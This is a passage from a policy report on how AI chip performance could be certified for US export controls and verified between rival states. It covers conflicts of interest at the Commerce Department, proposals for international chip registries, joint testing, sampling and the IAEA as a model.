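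Inspectors would have to do more than read labels. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers when the real servers were already in China.

### The government's own interests

The Commerce Department contains BIS, NIST and the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme promoting exports of American AI technology, including chips. The Commerce secretary is thus responsible both for promoting chip exports and for BIS and NIST, the two agencies most likely to certify that a chip may be exported. Tariff revenue from the tested chips adds to this conflict of interest.

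The government is also a customer. A national laboratory that has ordered a supercomputer from AMD needs AMD's engineers for years afterwards, and it might hesitate to issue a finding that closed a foreign market to the company. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. BIS's H200 rule disqualifies any laboratory with a stake in the exporter. By that standard, a federal laboratory could not test chips that Intel exports.

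NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, faced political pressure over a technical finding. In the early 1950s it tested a battery additive called AD-X2 and found it worthless. The manufacturer had supporters in Congress, and in 1953 the Commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. With AI chips, one administration might press for a figure below the limit to allow a sale, and another might press for one above it to stop a rival's purchase.

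The CMVP has had its own conflict of interest, because intelligence agencies benefit from encryption they can break. Its Canadian partner is a branch of the country's signals intelligence agency. 808bits lists Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, among the faults in validated products. NIST had approved the method as a standard with the support of the US National Security Agency (NSA), so laboratories certified modules that used it. NIST withdrew it after press reports in 2013 that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

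### Arguments for a government certifier

Even so, officials have advantages that private laboratories lack. BIS can demand design records and refuse a licence if the company withholds them, whereas a private laboratory can only decline the job, and the exporter may then find another that will do it without the records. Officials can also use classified information about a designer or its customers.

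Chip designers may trust a federal laboratory with their files more readily than a commercial one. A federal laboratory does not compete with them or seek contracts from them, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorisation. Using one would ease AMD's likely objection to giving its layout to a laboratory that also works for NVIDIA.

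Government bodies also answer to Congress, auditors and the courts. Anyone can look up a CMVP certificate or see how long a module has been waiting, whereas BIS has not named the laboratories that test H200s. Publicity also helped resolve the AD-X2 affair. Scientists protested, Weeks reinstated Astin within months, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the bureau's finding. This was possible because other scientists could examine the bureau's work. A TPP calculation based on secret design files would be harder to defend in public.

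NIST and its Canadian partner manage the CMVP jointly, which is a further safeguard because an American official who wanted to change a finding would risk a Canadian objection. However, Canada is a close ally and has little reason to suspect that the United States would understate a chip's performance.

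## Rival states checking each other's chips: proposals for international registries

If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI computing power, each would gain by understating the performance of its own chips, and each government could help its companies do so. Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a government that wants the true figure and can punish a false one. BIS can punish NVIDIA for a false figure, but the Chinese government would have little reason to punish Huawei for deceiving American inspectors, especially if it had asked Huawei to do so.

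States have deceived each other with false specifications before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares a chip register with the inventories of warships and their tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Each navy calculated its own tonnage. In the 1930s Germany told Britain that its battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, the limit at the time. The finished ship displaced more than 41,000.

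China also suspects American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. NVIDIA denied there were any. A government with such suspicions would probably also distrust an American laboratory's test equipment, which may well contain American chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, acknowledges that rivals may struggle to find a third party they all trust. It calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software used for verification, so that each can be confident there are no backdoors.

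### What an opponent can learn from a finished chip

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are pessimistic about inspecting advanced chips after manufacture. They know of no way to image a chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. In theory an inspector could sacrifice a chip, photographing each layer with a scanning microscope and then stripping it off to reach the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so testing a few dozen does not rule out a modified one elsewhere. Watching the chips being made would help, but foundries and designers guard their methods as trade secrets, and their governments would see a leak as a security risk.

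These problems are worst for someone looking for a backdoor, which might need only a few extra circuits in a single chip. A false performance figure should be easier to find. Doubling a chip's peak performance at the same clock speed takes roughly twice as many arithmetic units, which fill much of the die in a regular pattern. An inspector can count these units in a photograph too coarse to show single transistors. A state would also have to install thousands of such chips to gain much, and Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can seriously hinder a cheat who has to modify a lot of hardware.

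A rival state would depend on the designer for evidence about the clock speed and the firmware, as the H200 laboratories do. It would be in a weaker position than the laboratories, because the designer's government may tell the designer not to provide that evidence.

### What the registry proposals cover

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry that states could start with today's technology. Each country would report its data centres and count the AI chips in them. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips by their unique identifiers. The paper uses the criteria in US export controls to decide which chips count. China might object to these criteria because the United States wrote them to restrict China and can rewrite them at any time.

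They also suggest comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. The aim is to find undeclared chips, but the comparison could also expose declared chips that do more work than their listed specifications allow. It becomes unreliable when a building contains both old and new hardware.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that experts from each country review chip designs and check that a few randomly selected chips match them, which is the closest they come to proposing certification. This is meant to confirm that the chips contain agreed control mechanisms, such as one that reports a chip's location. The experts could also count the arithmetic units in the design, but Scher and Thiergart do not propose this.

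Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would begin with the United States and its allies. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a leading chip to a registry, from manufacture to destruction. Later stages would add random audits and control features on the chips. The registry would show who has each chip, but the outlined stages do not include a test of its performance.

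Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry in which chipmakers would report technical specifications, production volumes and sales. Inspectors from an international body or national regulators would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and buyers' records. Those documents could show that a foundry had made 50,000 chips instead of 40,000, but a false performance figure would probably appear in all of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that American and European agencies set the thresholds together with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but do not include China.

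Scher and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. An international technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also continue their own checks.

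The treaty would apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. To compare other chips with the H100, the authors use BIS's TPP formula, including its dense rate. Their figure for the H100 is 15,824 instead of 15,832 because they round its 16-bit rate down to 989. The register lists a chip's type but not its TPP, so someone would have to maintain an agreed table of types and figures. The draft does not assign this task, a gap that matters most for chips without a public datasheet. It also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

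A false entry in that table would matter. If a country declared a chip with the H100's performance at half its real TPP, its companies could keep 32 of them outside monitored buildings instead of 16. The memory limit would catch this in many cases. It is 1,280 gigabytes, and 32 chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes each have 2,560. For the H200 the memory limit is stricter than the TPP limit anyway:

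1,280 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.1

So only nine H200s could stay outside, whatever their declared TPP. Memory is also easier to check than TPP, since an X-ray shows the memory stacks. The weak point would be a chip with high arithmetic performance and little memory.

| Proposal | Who supplies the data | Who checks it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Each country | Inspectors; experts from each country for designs | Who establishes a chip's peak |
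| Belfield | Producers, sellers and resellers | Auditors, at random | Who tests performance |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers | Inspectors comparing records | Who tests a declared specification |
| Scher and colleagues | Each country | A technical body, and the US and China separately | Who calculates the TPP of an unfamiliar chip |

Proposals for international AI agreements commonly omit testing of a chip's specifications. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals and had no category for such testing. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of production and three include inspections of chip factories.

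### Accepting another country's certificate

Each state could certify its own chips and accept the other's certificates. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which an international body judges whether a country has written the agreed standards into its law, as in civil aviation and shipping, and national authorities check individual products. A designer would show its files only to its own government, which would protect its secrets from foreign competitors. The other state would get a list of models and figures, and would also have to trust the same national authority to confirm that the chips in the data centres matched the list.

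Foreign experts could review how well the authority works. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, evaluate each other this way. Reviewers might find that a laboratory was careless, but they would be less likely to notice that it had tested specially prepared chips on its government's orders.

Recent American policy on telecoms equipment suggests how such certificates would fare. Phones, routers and many other devices must pass radio tests before they go on sale in the United States. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies controlled by foreign adversaries, a group of countries that includes China. A 10 percent stake held by an adversary's government or a blacklisted company is enough to disqualify a laboratory. The FCC estimated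 that laboratories in China were testing about 75 percent of electronics for the American market.

The ban depended on who owned the laboratory, so a European testing company could keep using its site in Shenzhen. The FCC asked for comments on extending the ban, for example to laboratories under an adversary's jurisdiction, whoever owns them. In September 2025 it began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

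The FCC treated the nationality of these laboratories' owners as a conflict of interest and did not need to show that any laboratory had falsified a result. BIS takes a similar approach when it requires H200 laboratories to have their headquarters in the United States. If China reasoned the same way, it would reject every American laboratory. Both governments also have far more at stake in the performance of AI chips than in the radio signals of a phone.

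### How China assesses its own AI chips

Chinese chip designers, like American ones, declare their own peak performance figures. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000 if the figure is for dense computation.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tests AI chips and servers with an industry alliance. The China Electronics Standardization Institute leads a benchmark called AISBench, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has one called FlagPerf. Like MLPerf, these tests mainly measure how fast hardware runs real models, which helps Chinese buyers judge whether a domestic chip can replace one from NVIDIA. Another state body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation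 Center, assesses processors for security and reliability and publishes a list for official buyers.

None of these bodies seems to certify an upper limit on a chip's peak performance. China has had little reason to want such certification, because it does not restrict its own chips by how powerful they are. Its institutes, like MLPerf's reviewers, are used to catching inflated figures, not understated ones.

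There also seems to be no body whose findings on AI chip performance both governments accept. Chinese companies, including the chip designer Biren, have submitted results to MLPerf, but this does not bind either government. The two countries do cooperate on ordinary product testing, which is easier because neither gains from unsafe products. Both take part in an international scheme in which certification bodies accept each other's electrical safety reports, and their accreditation bodies have signed the same agreement on recognising laboratories.

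### Testing chips together

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar dispute over measuring nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two countries disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from a distance, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. They later agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

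American and Chinese engineers could test chips together in a neutral country. They would open a few to count the arithmetic units and run others at a fixed low clock speed. The chip's designer would have to disclose how many operations each unit does in a cycle, the top clock speed, and which units it has disabled and how. The designer could keep the circuits inside each unit secret.

If even this revealed too much, the engineers could use an information barrier, a device that reads confidential data and displays only a verdict. Here it would calculate the TPP from the design file and show whether the result matched the declaration. Both sides would have to trust the device, so the two teams could build it from simple chips with large features, which inspectors can image reliably, according to Harack and colleagues. The teams would also have to compare the file with photographs of opened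 chips, because a designer could feed the device a false file.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection for chips that are already on sale. TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B without Huawei's help, and a rival state can do the same with most commercial products. Designers have more to lose from disclosing unreleased chips, chips they use only in their own data centres, and the keys that authorise firmware.

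A joint test establishes the performance figure for a chip model but doesn't show which chips a country has installed. If the host country supplied the samples, it could supply slower chips than those it has installed. The other side should therefore choose serial numbers from the register on the day of the test and watch technicians remove those chips from the racks.

### Taking samples to one's own laboratory

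Each side could instead take home a random sample of the other's chips and test them with its own equipment, so it would not need to trust anyone else's instruments or staff. It would also know that the samples came from the racks, although the host could replace other chips after the inspectors left.

Giving a rival the chip reveals more than any other option, because the rival can take it apart layer by layer. The United States would have to hand over some of the NVIDIA chips that it does not let China buy. A few dozen would add almost nothing to China's computing power, but Huawei might learn from the design.

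The visitors could bring their equipment to the host country instead and leave with only the agreed readings. The host would worry about what else the equipment recorded. Arms inspectors have dealt with this by bringing two identical sets, so the host can pick one for the inspection and take the other apart.

If two national laboratories disagree about a chip's performance, no one has the authority to decide between them. A test that measured a speed above the declared figure would settle the matter if the other side could repeat the result, but two low readings would leave the question open.

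Firmware can also change after the visit. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a statement of which firmware it is running, and an inspector can check the signature from abroad. But the maker normally installs the key, so unless the inspector's government watched the installation, it is still relying on the maker's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) raises similar doubts about the counters that already record operations on chips such as the H100. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence when a state is determined to cheat.

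### An international inspectorate and the nuclear comparison

Many proposals for an AI inspectorate take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency, along with the design of the facilities that hold it. Inspectors count and weigh the containers, measure their radiation with the agency's own instruments, and send small samples to its laboratory in Austria or partner laboratories. Between visits the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

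Inspectors choose how many containers to measure by starting from the amount that matters. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms in each, someone who wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty four. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of those four, the inspectors need to measure:

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 88 containers

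The same formula works for a data centre with 10,000 registered chips, provided that every false chip fails the test:

| Falsely registered chips that would matter | Chips to test for a 90 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,340 |
| 100 | 228 |
| 1,000 | 23 |

States would have to agree on a threshold amount before they could agree on how many chips to test. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would require more than a thousand tests in a single building, which is feasible for reading serial numbers and perhaps for short speed tests, but not for opening chips.

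Plutonium is easier to account for than computing power. A scale can show that a container holds too much or too little, whereas a speed test can only show that a chip is faster than declared. Nuclear accountants can also add up what entered a plant, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. The same calculation would work for the number of chips delivered but not for their peak performance.

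Seals are also less useful. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, but new firmware can reach a chip over the network without breaking one. Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this with IAEA verification. For performance limits, that would require recording every firmware change in a log that the chip's maker could not edit.

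The IAEA's inspectors also deal with materials that do not change from year to year. An AI inspectorate would face new accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Huawei and others every year or two, each with its own way of counting units and limiting clock speed. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would largely avoid this problem because it also restricts research into faster AI chips, so the list of models would grow slowly. A registry that let chip development continue would need enough engineers to keep up with it.

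The inspectorate's engineers would see confidential files from competing companies in rival countries. The inspectorate could require them to read the files on the designer's premises and record only the agreed factors, and it could rotate inspectors of different nationalities, but skilled engineers could still remember good ideas they had seen.

START I, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, may be a closer precedent than nuclear safeguards because it covered the performance of missiles. An inspector cannot tell how far a missile will fly by looking at it, so each side gave the other almost all the data that its missiles transmitted in test flights, along with any playback equipment and format details needed to interpret it. Scher and colleagues cite this as a model for monitoring how chips are used, but it also suits checking the chips' specifications.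 Designers could hand over the clock settings and the record of disabled units, with the tools to read both from a chip.

An inspectorate also needs the power to announce an unwelcome result. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. If the veto covered rulings on a chip's TPP, either country could block a finding against its own chips. The authors expect both countries to keep verifying independently, so the other would still have its own evidence.

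Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest something similar for chips. At TSMC, inspectors could compare NVIDIA's and AMD's declarations with the layout files. They would learn little there about Huawei's newer chips, which come from foundries in China.
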